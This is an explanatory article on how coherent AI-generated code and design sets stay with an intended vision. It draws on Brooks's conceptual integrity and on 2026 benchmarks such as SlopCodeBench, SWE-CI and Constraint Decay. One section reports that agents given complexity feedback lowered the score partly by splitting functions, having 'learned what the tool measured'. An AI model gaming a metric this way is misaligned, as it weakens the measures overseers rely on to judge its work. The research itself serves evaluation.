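# Keeping many AI-generated artifacts consistent with one intended vision

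## What it means for many outputs to follow one vision

AI systems now produce sets of related outputs, such as the source files of a program, the screens of an app or the pictures in a children's book. The person who asks for a set usually wants all of it to follow one design, which can't be confirmed by checking each output separately. Suppose a town asks for three posters for its summer festival. Each poster is legible, correctly spelled and the right size, and has the right date. But the first calls the event "Harbour Festival", the second "Harbour Fest" and the third "Festival at the Harbour", and one has a teal background while the other two have navy. A proofreader who saw only one poster would pass it, but when the three hang together they seem to advertise different events.

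An *artifact* is one finished output that someone can check on its own, such as a poster, a source file or a proof file, and an *artifact set* is a group of artifacts meant to work or be read together. The *intended vision* is the style, constraints and purpose that the person in charge wants the whole set to follow, whether or not they are written down. *Cross-artifact coherence* is how well the artifacts agree with one another and with that vision. Fifty years ago, software engineers were asking whether human teams could keep a set coherent as it grew, and how anyone could tell. The same questions now apply to AI systems.

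### Conceptual integrity

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks says a system has *conceptual integrity* when it reflects "one set of design ideas", and he calls this the most important consideration in system design. The book draws on his work managing the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1960s. The chapter *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design* illustrates the idea with cathedrals. In most of them, a visitor can see where one generation of builders stopped and the next began, because the later builders wanted to improve on the earlier ones. At Reims, eight generations each gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the essentials of one plan. Brooks says that good features that do not fit a system's basic concepts are "best left out", and that if many important ones do not fit, the designers should scrap the system and start again from different concepts.

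Brooks's reason was ease of use. A program exists to make a computer easier to use, but each new function gives the user more to learn and remember, so he judged a design by its ratio of function to conceptual complexity. His remedy was to have one person, or a very few who agree, write the specification (a written statement of what the parts must do or how to build them) and have many people implement it. He had done the opposite on the operating system OS/360. A manager with ten architects asked for ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed, and Brooks instead accepted another manager's offer to write them on time with 150 programmers. The specifications were still three months late, and he estimated that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is Brooks's recollection of one project, and he says that other factors also entered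 into the decision.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, returned to Brooks's passage in May 2026 in a short note, *Mythical Man Month* (2026), which calls conceptual integrity perhaps the most enduring lesson he took from the book. The note does not mention AI, but a few weeks earlier, in *Fragments* of 14 April (Fowler, 2026), he had written about agents, language models that act in steps using tools such as a file editor and a terminal. He was adding a capability to the program that makes his music playlists. The work dragged, and he considered giving it to a coding agent. Then he noticed that he was building a facility he did not need, and without it the job took a couple of dozen lines. An agent might well have finished the complicated version faster, and Fowler wondered whether he would simply have approved it. He quotes the engineer Bryan Cantrill on why this might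 happen: "Work costs nothing to an LLM."

The programmer Simon Willison makes the link to Brooks explicit in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* (2026). He argues that the time it took to build a feature used to impose discipline. Developers would drop an odd idea if it would take a week, but it is much easier to justify if it takes an hour. The software then grows "little weird bumps", and decisions about it become harder as it loses its integrity. Claire Giordano, who was interviewing him, compared the result to the Winchester Mystery House, a mansion whose owner kept adding rooms for about forty years.

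Another programmer, Wes McKinney, reports that on two of his own projects, agents started to struggle with code earlier agents had written as the total neared 100,000 lines. He also expects separate agent sessions to produce contradictory plans that a human must then reconcile. Brooks had already distinguished these two causes of incoherence, attributing the loss of unity in cathedrals to a succession of designers over time, and in programs mostly to many people designing parts separately. Agents make it easy for both to occur. McKinney adds that models are improving fast enough for his complaints to look quaint in two years.

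None of these writers measured coherence. Larsen and Moghaddam, cited in the literature review of *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), did measure architectural smells (recognised signs of poor program structure) and found no change in their number after Java projects adopted agents. This gives less cause for alarm, but it does not refute Willison, because a needless feature can be cleanly built and so not register in a count of structural faults. The claim that agents erode conceptual integrity therefore depends on what one counts.

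### What stays constant, and compared with what

The posters could fail to match in style, constraints or intent. *Style* covers choices where several options would work but the whole set should use the same one, such as a palette, a tone of voice or a way of naming functions. A *constraint* is a requirement that an artifact either meets or fails, such as that the date must be 12 July or that one part of a program may not call another. *Intent* is the purpose that style and constraints serve. If the town wanted families to come, three posters that advertise only the beer tent would miss the intent, even if they matched in style and met every constraint.

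People can turn a style preference into a constraint by writing an automated check that each file either passes or fails. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team used the company's Codex agents to write all the code for a product of about a million lines in five months. The team divided the code of each business domain into ordered layers and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction. It enforced this order with static checkers, which are programs that test code against written rules without running it. It also used checkers to enforce rules on naming and file size, which it called "taste invariants".

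Intent is harder to pin down in this way. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term *intent debt* for what builds up when a project keeps a poor record of the goals and constraints that should guide it (described in Fowler, *Fragments*, 2 April 2026). On Lopopolo's team, if the engineers had agreed on a design pattern in a chat thread, the agents had no access to it until someone added it to the repository. Some of what a person wants is never written down, even in a chat thread. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on how to supervise such agents, acknowledges that no check can establish correctness if the human did not clearly specify what they wanted. A specification therefore records only part of the intended vision, and an artifact can satisfy it fully and still disappoint the person who wrote it.

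An artifact can be compared with the other artifacts in its set or with the specification. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores these comparisons separately in a benchmark of 228 design tasks across 19 fields, from packaging to architecture. For both, the same AI judge (a model that scores the outputs of other models) decides whether two images show the same object. The result counts towards "identity consistency" when the second image comes from the system's own earlier output, and towards "reference fidelity" when it comes from the client. Two further scores measure whether the set shares visual rules such as palette and typography, and what proportion of the brief's factual constraints, such as names and dimensions, hold in every file they apply to.

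A set of artifacts can look consistent and still break many of the factual constraints it was given. On tasks that asked for 24 artifacts, Codex running the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91 out of 100 for shared visual rules and satisfied 69% of the factual constraints. Design Anything, the system that Ren and colleagues built, scored 87 and 92% with the same underlying model. The gap between 91 and 87 means little, since repeat scorings of the same files differ by about three points. The 23-point gap in factual constraints is more meaningful, and no one could have predicted it from the visual scores. Because the two scores measure different properties, they show that a uniform look doesn't guarantee compliance, but they don't show that a whole set breaks the same rule in the same way.

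That can happen too, as Lopopolo describes. Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so new files agree with old ones and a bad early choice can become the house style. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Later it wrote its principles down as mechanical rules and set background agents to look for departures from them. Lopopolo is satisfied with the results so far, but gives no figures for coherence and concedes that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over years.

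### Offset, scatter and drift

An invented example makes the difference between uniform and correct exact. Suppose an app has a *design system*, the shared components, colours, type and spacing rules that its screens should use, and that it specifies buttons with a corner radius of 8 pixels. Three agents each produce four screens. The usual way to score such a set against its specification is the mean squared error: take each radius's distance from 8, square it, and average. With $x_i$ for the radius on screen $i$, $\bar{x}$ for the average radius, $s$ for the specified value and $n$ for the number of screens, the score splits into two parts:

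$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - s)^2 = (\bar{x} - s)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

This follows from writing each distance $x_i - s$ as $(x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - s)$, squaring it, and averaging over the screens. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves the squared average offset, $(\bar{x} - s)^2$, which measures how far the set as a whole is from the specification, and the variance, which measures how far the screens are from one another.

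| Set | Radii in pixels | Average | Mean squared error | Squared average offset | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 4, 8, 8, 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8, 9, 10, 11 (in order of production) | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Set A's screens are all wrong in the same way, so a reviewer who compared them only with each other would find no variance and nothing to fix. Set B is right on average, so a reviewer who checked only the average would pass it even though its screens disagree. Disagreement among artifacts that has no trend over time is called *scatter*.

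Set C has the lowest error of the three but may be the most worrying. Its first screen is right, and each later one is a pixel further off. This is *drift*, a departure from the intended vision that grows as an agent produces more artifacts or makes more changes. A check that compared each screen with the previous one and allowed a one-pixel difference would pass every screen. If the pattern continued, the twentieth screen would have a radius of 27 pixels.

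The formula cannot show drift because it does not depend on the order in which the artifacts were produced. If the same agent had produced the radii in the order 10, 8, 11, 9, the error would still be 3.5, split in the same way, but there would be no drift. A simple measure of drift is the slope of a straight line fitted to each artifact's distance from the specification, in order of production. For set C, the distances are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the slope is one pixel per screen. In the reshuffled version they are 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the slope is zero. The slope is also zero for set A, where every artifact is equally far from the specification.

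The line is fitted to the distances from 8 rather than to the radii themselves because the two can give different results. If set B were produced in the table's order, a line fitted to its radii would rise by 2.4 pixels per screen, yet the last screen would be no further from 8 than the first. Four screens are also very few. A slope fitted to real data needs many artifacts, and some assurance that the later ones were not simply harder to make.

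An agent can fail more constraints on larger projects without drifting from the brief. In the benchmark of Ren and colleagues, 38 of the projects come in three sizes, and Codex satisfied 85% of constraints with 6 artifacts, 76% with 14 and 69% with 24. But the share of individual checks it passed, each testing one constraint against one file, hardly changed, at 87%, 89% and 86%. A constraint counts as satisfied only if every file it applies to complies, and the average number of those files rose from 2.3 to 5.9, so a steady rate of small misses spoiled more constraints in the larger projects. Of the 191 constraints that Codex failed and for which the researchers had file-by-file records, 117 held in at least half of their files.

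The client of the 24-artifact project is worse off whether the files miss constraints at a steady rate or drift from the vision, but the remedies differ. Steady misses would call for checking every file, while drift would require catching the first departure before later work builds on it. Ren and colleagues scored finished files, and they note that their statistics cannot identify when a constraint was lost. People disagree about whether those who oversee AI systems should give drift separate attention, and scores of this kind cannot settle the question.

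### Four kinds of measure

Studies of coherence rely on static checkers, on statistics computed from code or text, on AI judges and on expert review.

A static checker takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. It needs a written rule, and it usually counts violations without considering how serious each one is. A checker for the 8-pixel rule would report four violations in set A, two in set B and three in set C, so it would rank B above C, whereas the squared error ranked C above B. Ordinary software tests can't replace a static checker, because they run the program to see whether it works. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* notes that passing them is little evidence that a change respects design constraints.

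Researchers can compute statistics, such as the amount of duplicated code, the average length of a function or the range of words in a chapter, without a rule from the client. They can do this after every change, which makes statistics useful for finding trends. But statistics don't show whether a change is good or bad. A program may grow more complicated because its agent is careless or because its users asked for more, and the measured complexity is the same in both cases.

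AI judges can assess things that no rule captures, such as whether the otter on page nine is the same one as on page two, but they need to be tested first. Ren and colleagues had two professional designers label samples independently, then compared their judges with the labels on which both designers agreed. The judge that checked shared visual rules matched the designers on 92% of items, and the one that checked object identity matched them on 94%. But the first judge scored Design Anything's sets about 9 points lower than the designers did, and sets from OpenDesign, a rival system, 2 points higher. The second overestimated how often two images showed the same object, by 3 points for Design Anything and by 14 for JarvisHub, another rival. The overall agreement rates don't show these biases, which matter when the judges are used to rank systems.

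According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, deterministic tools reliably find duplicated code, style violations and breaches of the architecture. AI reviewers find some over-engineered solutions and some code that does the same job as other code but is written differently, though they cost more and are less dependable. Neither reliably catches unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions. These are the author's judgements from practice, without error rates, but they suggest that the fault Willison describes, a feature nobody should have added, is among the hardest to catch automatically.

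Experts can judge a set against an intention that nobody wrote down. In a study by Ren and colleagues, twelve designers compared whole sets without knowing which system had made them, and said which they would hand to the client. They chose Design Anything over Codex in 70% of judgements, in line with the constraint scores. Other choices did not match the automatic scores. With the same underlying model, OpenDesign scored 88 for shared visual rules and JarvisHub 65, yet the designers picked Design Anything over OpenDesign 82% of the time and over JarvisHub only 51% of the time. The consistency score did not capture what the designers valued in JarvisHub's less uniform sets, and their choices alone don't show what that was.

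## A program extended step by step by the same agent

A program that one agent keeps extending is useful for studying drift, because each version builds on the last and the versions can be measured in order. Most coding benchmarks don't allow this. They give the agent one request and a codebase written by people, then score whether the result passes the tests, so a fix that makes later changes harder scores as well as one that doesn't. SlopCodeBench, released in March 2026 by a team led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, requires the agent to build on its own earlier decisions.

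### How the benchmark works

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, such as a backup scheduler, a password manager and a spreadsheet grader. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and writes a program. At each later one, it receives an extension of the specification and has to change its existing program. The agent keeps its files but not its conversation, so it has the old code without the reasoning behind it.

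The specifications cover only what a user could observe, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions. The team scores the program with tests the agent never sees, which run it on a set of inputs and compare its output with the correct answers.

One of the problems, a code-search tool, shows how an early choice can make later work harder. At checkpoint 1 the tool only has to search Python files for an exact string or a text pattern. Checkpoint 2 adds JavaScript and C++. Checkpoint 3 adds patterns that match the structure of code rather than its text. These patterns can contain placeholders, and a placeholder that appears twice must match the same thing both times. The pattern `$X == $X` would find `total == total`, which is probably a mistake in the code being searched, but not `total == count`. A plain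 text search can't do this reliably, so the tool now has to parse each file using its language's grammar. Later checkpoints add automatic rewriting of the matched code, including what to do when two rewrites conflict.

Suppose the agent wrote its first version as a single function that goes through the rules and searches the text for each one. That works well for checkpoint 1. When checkpoint 3 adds a new kind of rule, the agent can restructure the function or add another branch, which is quicker. In a run that the team published, the function was 117 lines long by checkpoint 5, checked the kind of rule in more than one place, and contained nearly all the branching in the program. An agent that had given each kind of rule its own search function would have had less to untangle, but the first specification did not require that.

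### Erosion and verbosity

The team's main measure is based on *cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976 to count the independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop usually adds one. More paths mean more cases for a reader to keep in mind and a tester to try.

Each function $f$ then gets a *mass*, which combines its complexity with its number of lines:

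$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Because of the square root, a function four times as long as another of the same complexity has only twice the mass. *Erosion* is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

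An invented program with three functions shows how the score changes. The functions have complexities of 4, 6 and 20 and lengths of 16, 25 and 100 lines, so their masses are 16, 30 and 200. The table shows what happens if the agent adds a feature to the largest function, puts the feature in a new function, or splits the largest function in three without adding a feature.

| Version | Functions (complexity, lines) | Mass above 10 | Total mass | Erosion |
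|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 16), (6, 25), (20, 100) | 200 | 246 | 0.81 |
| Feature added to the largest function | (4, 16), (6, 25), (26, 144) | 312 | 358 | 0.87 |
| Feature put in a new function | (4, 16), (6, 25), (20, 100), (6, 36) | 200 | 282 | 0.71 |
| Largest function split in three | (4, 16), (6, 25), (8, 34), (7, 33), (7, 33) | 0 | 173 | 0 |

In the third row, erosion falls although the large function is unchanged. In the last row, it falls to zero although the program still has all its original branches. A function of complexity 20 has 19 branches, and the three pieces have 7, 6 and 6. Whether the split is an improvement depends on whether the pieces make sense separately, which the formula does not measure.

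*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, lists 205 rules for these patterns on its public *SlopCode Bench* page. One flags code that converts data to text and immediately converts it back.

### What happened to the code

Orlanski's team tested 15 agents and found that erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

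Claude Opus 4.7, for example, worked on a problem called `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The tool's main function began at 38 lines with a complexity of 13, and used one of Python's standard libraries to read command-line options. Complexity rose at every checkpoint, and by the eighth the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven options, and it never wrote one helper to handle them all.

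The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents were repeating code they had already written, much as Lopopolo saw Codex copy whatever patterns it found in the repository. Models also differ in how their programs go wrong. In a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski says that Claude Opus 4.6 copies and sprawls, while GPT-5.3 Codex adds too many layers of abstraction. Both still produced oversized functions, so quite different programs can have similar erosion scores.

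No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best agent, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict measure, which counts a checkpoint only if the agent has also solved every earlier one. One early mistake therefore makes every later checkpoint count as failed, so a low strict score is poor evidence of drift. When the team counted only the tests for the newest checkpoint, GPT-5.5 solved 28% of checkpoints, and it passed the core tests at 67%.

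Erosion didn't predict these failures either. Its correlation with passing the next checkpoint was −0.02, effectively zero, and its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.17. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. On this evidence, erosion describes the code but isn't yet a useful sign that the agent is about to fail. A few checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to do damage.

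Newer models have reduced verbosity more than erosion. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the best strict score in November 2026 was 16.3% (32 of 196 checkpoints), from GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, against 29 checkpoints for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was half that of GPT-5.5 (0.16 against 0.32), but its erosion was higher (0.56 against 0.49). The most eroded code, at 0.79, came from another recent model, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Effort also affects erosion, which for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the highest setting. The leaderboard gives only one average for each run, so it can't show whether newer models' code declines more slowly. It has no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

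### The human baseline

Human-written code also gets messier over time, so the team measured 473 maintained Python repositories in the same way, sampling up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per version | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per version | 0.014 | 0.002 |
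| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The gap in average erosion is not due to the fame of the projects that the agents were compared with. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33, and famous ones with more than 10,000 averaged 0.37. However, the agents were given an unusual standard prompt, which was to write a program that fully solves the specification, with the added line "That is all you need to do." People who maintain a public repository for years have reasons to keep it tidy, and this prompt removed those reasons for the agents.

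The comparison of growth rates is weaker. For an agent, each version adds a whole new specification to a small program. For a human project, a version is the gap between two sampled commits, in a codebase that may have two million lines, where any one change barely affects the measurements. The human growth figures are also medians. Agents' code probably declined more often and by more, but the fivefold difference in speed that the erosion figures suggest depends heavily on what counts as a step.

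### Asking for better code, and measuring it

A better prompt should help if the agents wrote messy code because nobody asked for cleaner code. The team tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed habits to avoid, including huge functions, long chains of `if` statements and trivial wrappers. The other required a plan before any code and included some of the same style rules. The agents received these instructions again at each checkpoint. The table shows average erosion, with the strict solve rate in brackets.

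| Model | Standard prompt | Habits to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 (11.2%) | 0.42 (11.2%) | 0.55 (8.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 (10.7%) | 0.28 (9.2%) | 0.39 (9.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.29 (8.2%) |

The list of habits cut erosion by between 34% and 58%, more than the "up to a third" in the team's summary, and cut verbosity by between 28% and 36%. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had less erosion than the human average, so a good part of the gap between agents and people came from the agents' instructions. However, the solve rate fell in most cases, and spending per checkpoint rose by about 12%.

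But the prompts barely changed how fast the code got worse. In the terms of the button example, they reduced the offset but not the drift. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of habits, ended with cleaner code than it started with.

Measuring the code during the work had a much larger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool computed the complexity of the affected functions and sent the agent a short message naming those with a complexity above 6. To separate the effect of the measurements from that of repeated reminders, a second group of agents received the same advice about clean code after every change, but no measurements.

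The reminders alone lowered final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38 compared with no messages, but still left it between 0.05 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 0.70 (GPT-6 Luna). When the messages also included the measurements, erosion nearly disappeared for all four models, and the average stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Telling an agent which function is too complex evidently works better than telling it that functions should be simple. This is the same approach as Lopopolo's automated checks, applied while the agent is still working.

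This cures drift in one sense, since a score that used to climb now stays flat, but the last row of the invented example shows a problem. To measure how much of the improvement came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues took the finished programs and merged every eligible helper that only one other function used back into that function. For three of the models, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained.

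The rest may still be real improvement, because a well-chosen split helps the reader and merging the pieces hides that benefit. The researchers manually reviewed the 20 largest reductions in two models' runs, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named, testable ideas, although those examples came from more than one benchmark. Total branching also fell by 14–21% for the same three models on SlopCodeBench. Still, the agents had learned what the tool measured, so a score near zero is now less informative about the code than before.

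The researchers also found that cleaner code made no detectable difference to any single model's hidden-test results. One pooled analysis of agents that received reports on both complexity and test coverage suggested a small drop on SlopCodeBench. The researchers suspect the programs are too small for good structure to help, and propose a benchmark with much longer sequences of changes to test this.

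### Bad structure or a lost vision?

Rising erosion in SlopCodeBench shows that code is piling up in large functions, which most programmers would dislike whatever the plan was. It can't show that an agent departed from a plan, because the specifications deliberately leave the internal structure open and the agents had no design to follow.

A program can score badly on verbosity or erosion and still match its intended vision, or score well and be inconsistent. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45, as high as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. If its maintainers want people to be able to read each model on its own, the duplication is part of the intended vision. A program could also consist entirely of short, simple functions, half of which raise an error on bad input while the other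 half return nothing. Its erosion would be zero, but it would follow two incompatible ideas about how to handle bad input.

Something close to that second program does occur. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of selected functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents the same follow-on tasks, once with the human code and once with the agent code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are now old, and the researchers ran each task only once per condition.

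They then looked at 405 cases in which one version led to success and the other to failure. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which version would succeed, but differences in cyclomatic complexity did not. Where an agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.8 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The effect is modest, and the whole statistical model explains only a small part of the outcomes. An AI judge could trace the failing test back to the changed behaviour in about a fifth of the cases it examined.

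Even so, this is closer to a departure from the intended vision than anything erosion measures. How a project handles bad input is a convention that its developers share but seldom write down, and the rest of the code relies on it. The agents broke this convention in functions that passed every test and looked no more complicated than the originals.

The agent also abandoned a design in the `forge` program, though this one was its own. It first planned for a library to read the options, but ended up with a different design, written out seven times. Brooks described similar changes of design in cathedrals. The erosion measure rose only because the new code happened to be bulky.

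Agents seem to find it harder to work on their own earlier code than on a sound codebase from elsewhere. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a completed reference program than when they built and maintained their own. Some of this gap may come from errors in the agent's own program that later tests pick up again, rather than from its design. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running the same later request on human code, on agent code that has passed hidden tests and on unchecked agent code. This allows the effect of who wrote the code to be examined separately from the effect of checking it.

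### Upkeep of a program that people designed

An agent that joins an existing project inherits a design. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from 68 Python repositories. Each task uses an earlier and a later version of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the earlier version and try to make it pass the later version's tests.

Two agents share the work. The "architect" reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements in plain language. The "programmer" implements them. The system then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats for at most 20 rounds. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, failing tests guide the work throughout, and people designed the code that the agents start from. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used the published release, which has since grown to 226 tasks.

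After each round, Chen and colleagues compute how much of the gap the agents have closed. If the starting code passes 40 tests and the target passes 60, code that passes 50 scores 0.5. Code that falls back to 30 scores −0.25, because it has lost a quarter of the tests that used to pass. With $a_i$ for the score after round $i$ and $N$ for the number of rounds, the overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average:

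$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}$$

Every round counts equally when $\gamma$ is 1, and later rounds count more when it is larger. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three rounds, and another scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both average 0.4, but with $\gamma = 2$ the first gets 0.49 and the second 0.31. The measure therefore depends on the order of events, unlike the squared error in the button example.

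Most of the 20 models caused *regressions*, meaning changes that make a previously passing test fail, in more than three quarters of their tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of their tasks. Newer models from the same company always had higher EvoScores. The study dates from March 2026, so today's models would probably do better.

It is less clear that the agents got worse as they went on. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 of them each regression tended to affect fewer tests. The researchers suggest that agents settle the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, a falling score would reflect harder requirements rather than drift. An excellent score can also mislead, because an agent can get one by passing everything in two rounds, without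 having to maintain its own work for long.

The researchers also compared the agents' successful solutions with the human developers' code for the same change. Of the 20 models, 15 scored better than the humans on Pylint, a static tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines than the humans, who the researchers thought had used the extra lines to invest in structure that the agents skipped.

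That reading is plausible, though a smaller change is sometimes simply better. The index, like erosion, is also a general formula, not tailored to any of the 68 projects. An agent could score badly while respecting the maintainers' design, or score well while ignoring it. To tell whether an agent respected the design, someone has to write the architecture down in advance, with a check for each rule.

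## A web service built to a prescribed architecture

The effect of an architecture on agents is easiest to see when a program's behaviour stays fixed and only the rules for building it change. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) make this comparison in *Constraint Decay* using a web service, the part of a website that runs on a server and answers requests from browsers and apps. They presented the work at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, but the models they tested, such as GPT-5.2, are several versions behind today's.

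The service, Conduit, is a blogging site where users write articles, comment on them, mark favourites and follow each other. A specification of about 500 lines lists its 19 *endpoints*, the addresses that other programs send requests to, and the form each response must take. This specification is the service's *API contract*, and it was the same in every task.

### One contract, ten sets of rules

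The agents had to build Conduit from an empty folder in one of eight *web frameworks*, libraries that do the routine work of receiving requests and sending replies. Four of the frameworks are for Python (Flask, Django, FastAPI and aiohttp) and four for JavaScript (Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono). A task could add up to three further rules:

- A *layered architecture* divides the code into routes, which receive requests; services, which decide what to do; repositories, which store and fetch data; and models, which define the data. Each layer has its own folder and may depend only on the layer below it.
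- A *database* keeps the data after the program stops. The rule named either SQLite, which uses a single file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.
- An *object-relational mapper* lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects, so a programmer can write something like `article.save()` instead of a command in SQL, the usual database language. The rule named SQLAlchemy for Python and Sequelize for JavaScript.

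Tasks range from level L0, with none of these rules, to L3, with all three. Because a mapper needs a database and there are two databases to choose from, the rules can be combined in ten ways. Eight frameworks with ten combinations each give 80 tasks.

The researchers tested whether a finished service worked by sending it 32 requests and checking 291 assertions about the answers, such as whether an article became a favourite after a user marked it as one. The requests run in a fixed order, and many depend on earlier ones. For example, users can't post comments if the login is broken, so one bug can make a large share of the assertions fail.

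Three static checkers tested the structure. The architecture checker requires at least three of the four layers to have their own folders, and reports a violation if any file imports from a layer above its own. The database checker searches for signs of the right database, such as an address beginning `postgresql://`, and of the wrong one. The mapper checker searches only for signs of the right mapper. A service that broke any of its rules scored zero, however many assertions it passed.

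### What the rules cost

Each model ran in Mini-SWE-Agent, OpenHands, or both, which are agent programs that supply the model's tools. The table shows the average percentage of assertions passed for three of the eight more capable model-program pairings, and for all eight together.

| Model and agent program | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 | −17.0 |
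| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 | −45.4 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 | −30.2 |
| Average of eight | 78.1 | 67.2 | 52.9 | 48.5 | −29.6 |

Weaker models scored close to zero at L3. The best pairing, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, passed 78.6% of assertions at that level, but only 8.3% of its runs produced a service that passed them all.

GPT-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern of steady decline. To save money, the researchers ran it on 16 of the tasks, which add the architecture rule first, then PostgreSQL, then the mapper. Its score fell by 51 points over the first two rules and recovered 21 with the third. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming a mapper made it clearer how the code should access the data. With four tasks at each level, some of the recovery could also be chance. MiniMax-M2.5, on the same 16 tasks, did slightly better with the architecture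 than without it.

The researchers estimated the effect of each rule by comparing pairs of tasks that were identical except for that rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the layered architecture by 9.1. Requiring a mapper lowered it by 1.5 points for SQLAlchemy and 0.6 for Sequelize, both less than the margin of error.

Some of the database effect must come from extra work, because requiring PostgreSQL means an agent has to write queries and set up a connection. Without that rule, it can keep the articles in the program's memory. The layered architecture is a better test of how following a design affects agents' performance, because the program does the same things and only the arrangement of the code changes. It lowered performance about half as much as the PostgreSQL requirement did.

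The framework mattered more than any single rule. Averaged over three models and all levels, agents passed about 50% of assertions with Express, Koa and Flask, but only 25% with Django, 24% with FastAPI and 19% with Hono. The researchers attribute Django's and FastAPI's results to conventional behaviour that isn't spelled out in code. Similarly, Fastify rejects certain requests without content by default, which caused half of the logic errors in MiniMax-M2.5's failed runs. The ranking isn't stable, though. In OpenHands, GPT-5-mini scored 66.5% with Django, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 17.4%.

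### Rules kept, function broken

Most of the "constraint decay" did not come from agents gradually ceasing to obey the rules. When Dente and colleagues removed the penalty for breaking a rule, the average fall was still 28 points. They also had GPT-5.2 classify the 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent, and it attributed only 1% to a broken rule. In 71%, the server started and had the right endpoints but behaved incorrectly. Nearly half of those errors were database queries that returned the wrong records or crashed.

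So the agents mostly built the structure that the prompt described but failed to make it work. The experiment doesn't test drift either, because each task starts from an empty folder and the number of rules is what increases from L0 to L3. It measures how much an agent's performance drops when it tries to follow a prescribed design.

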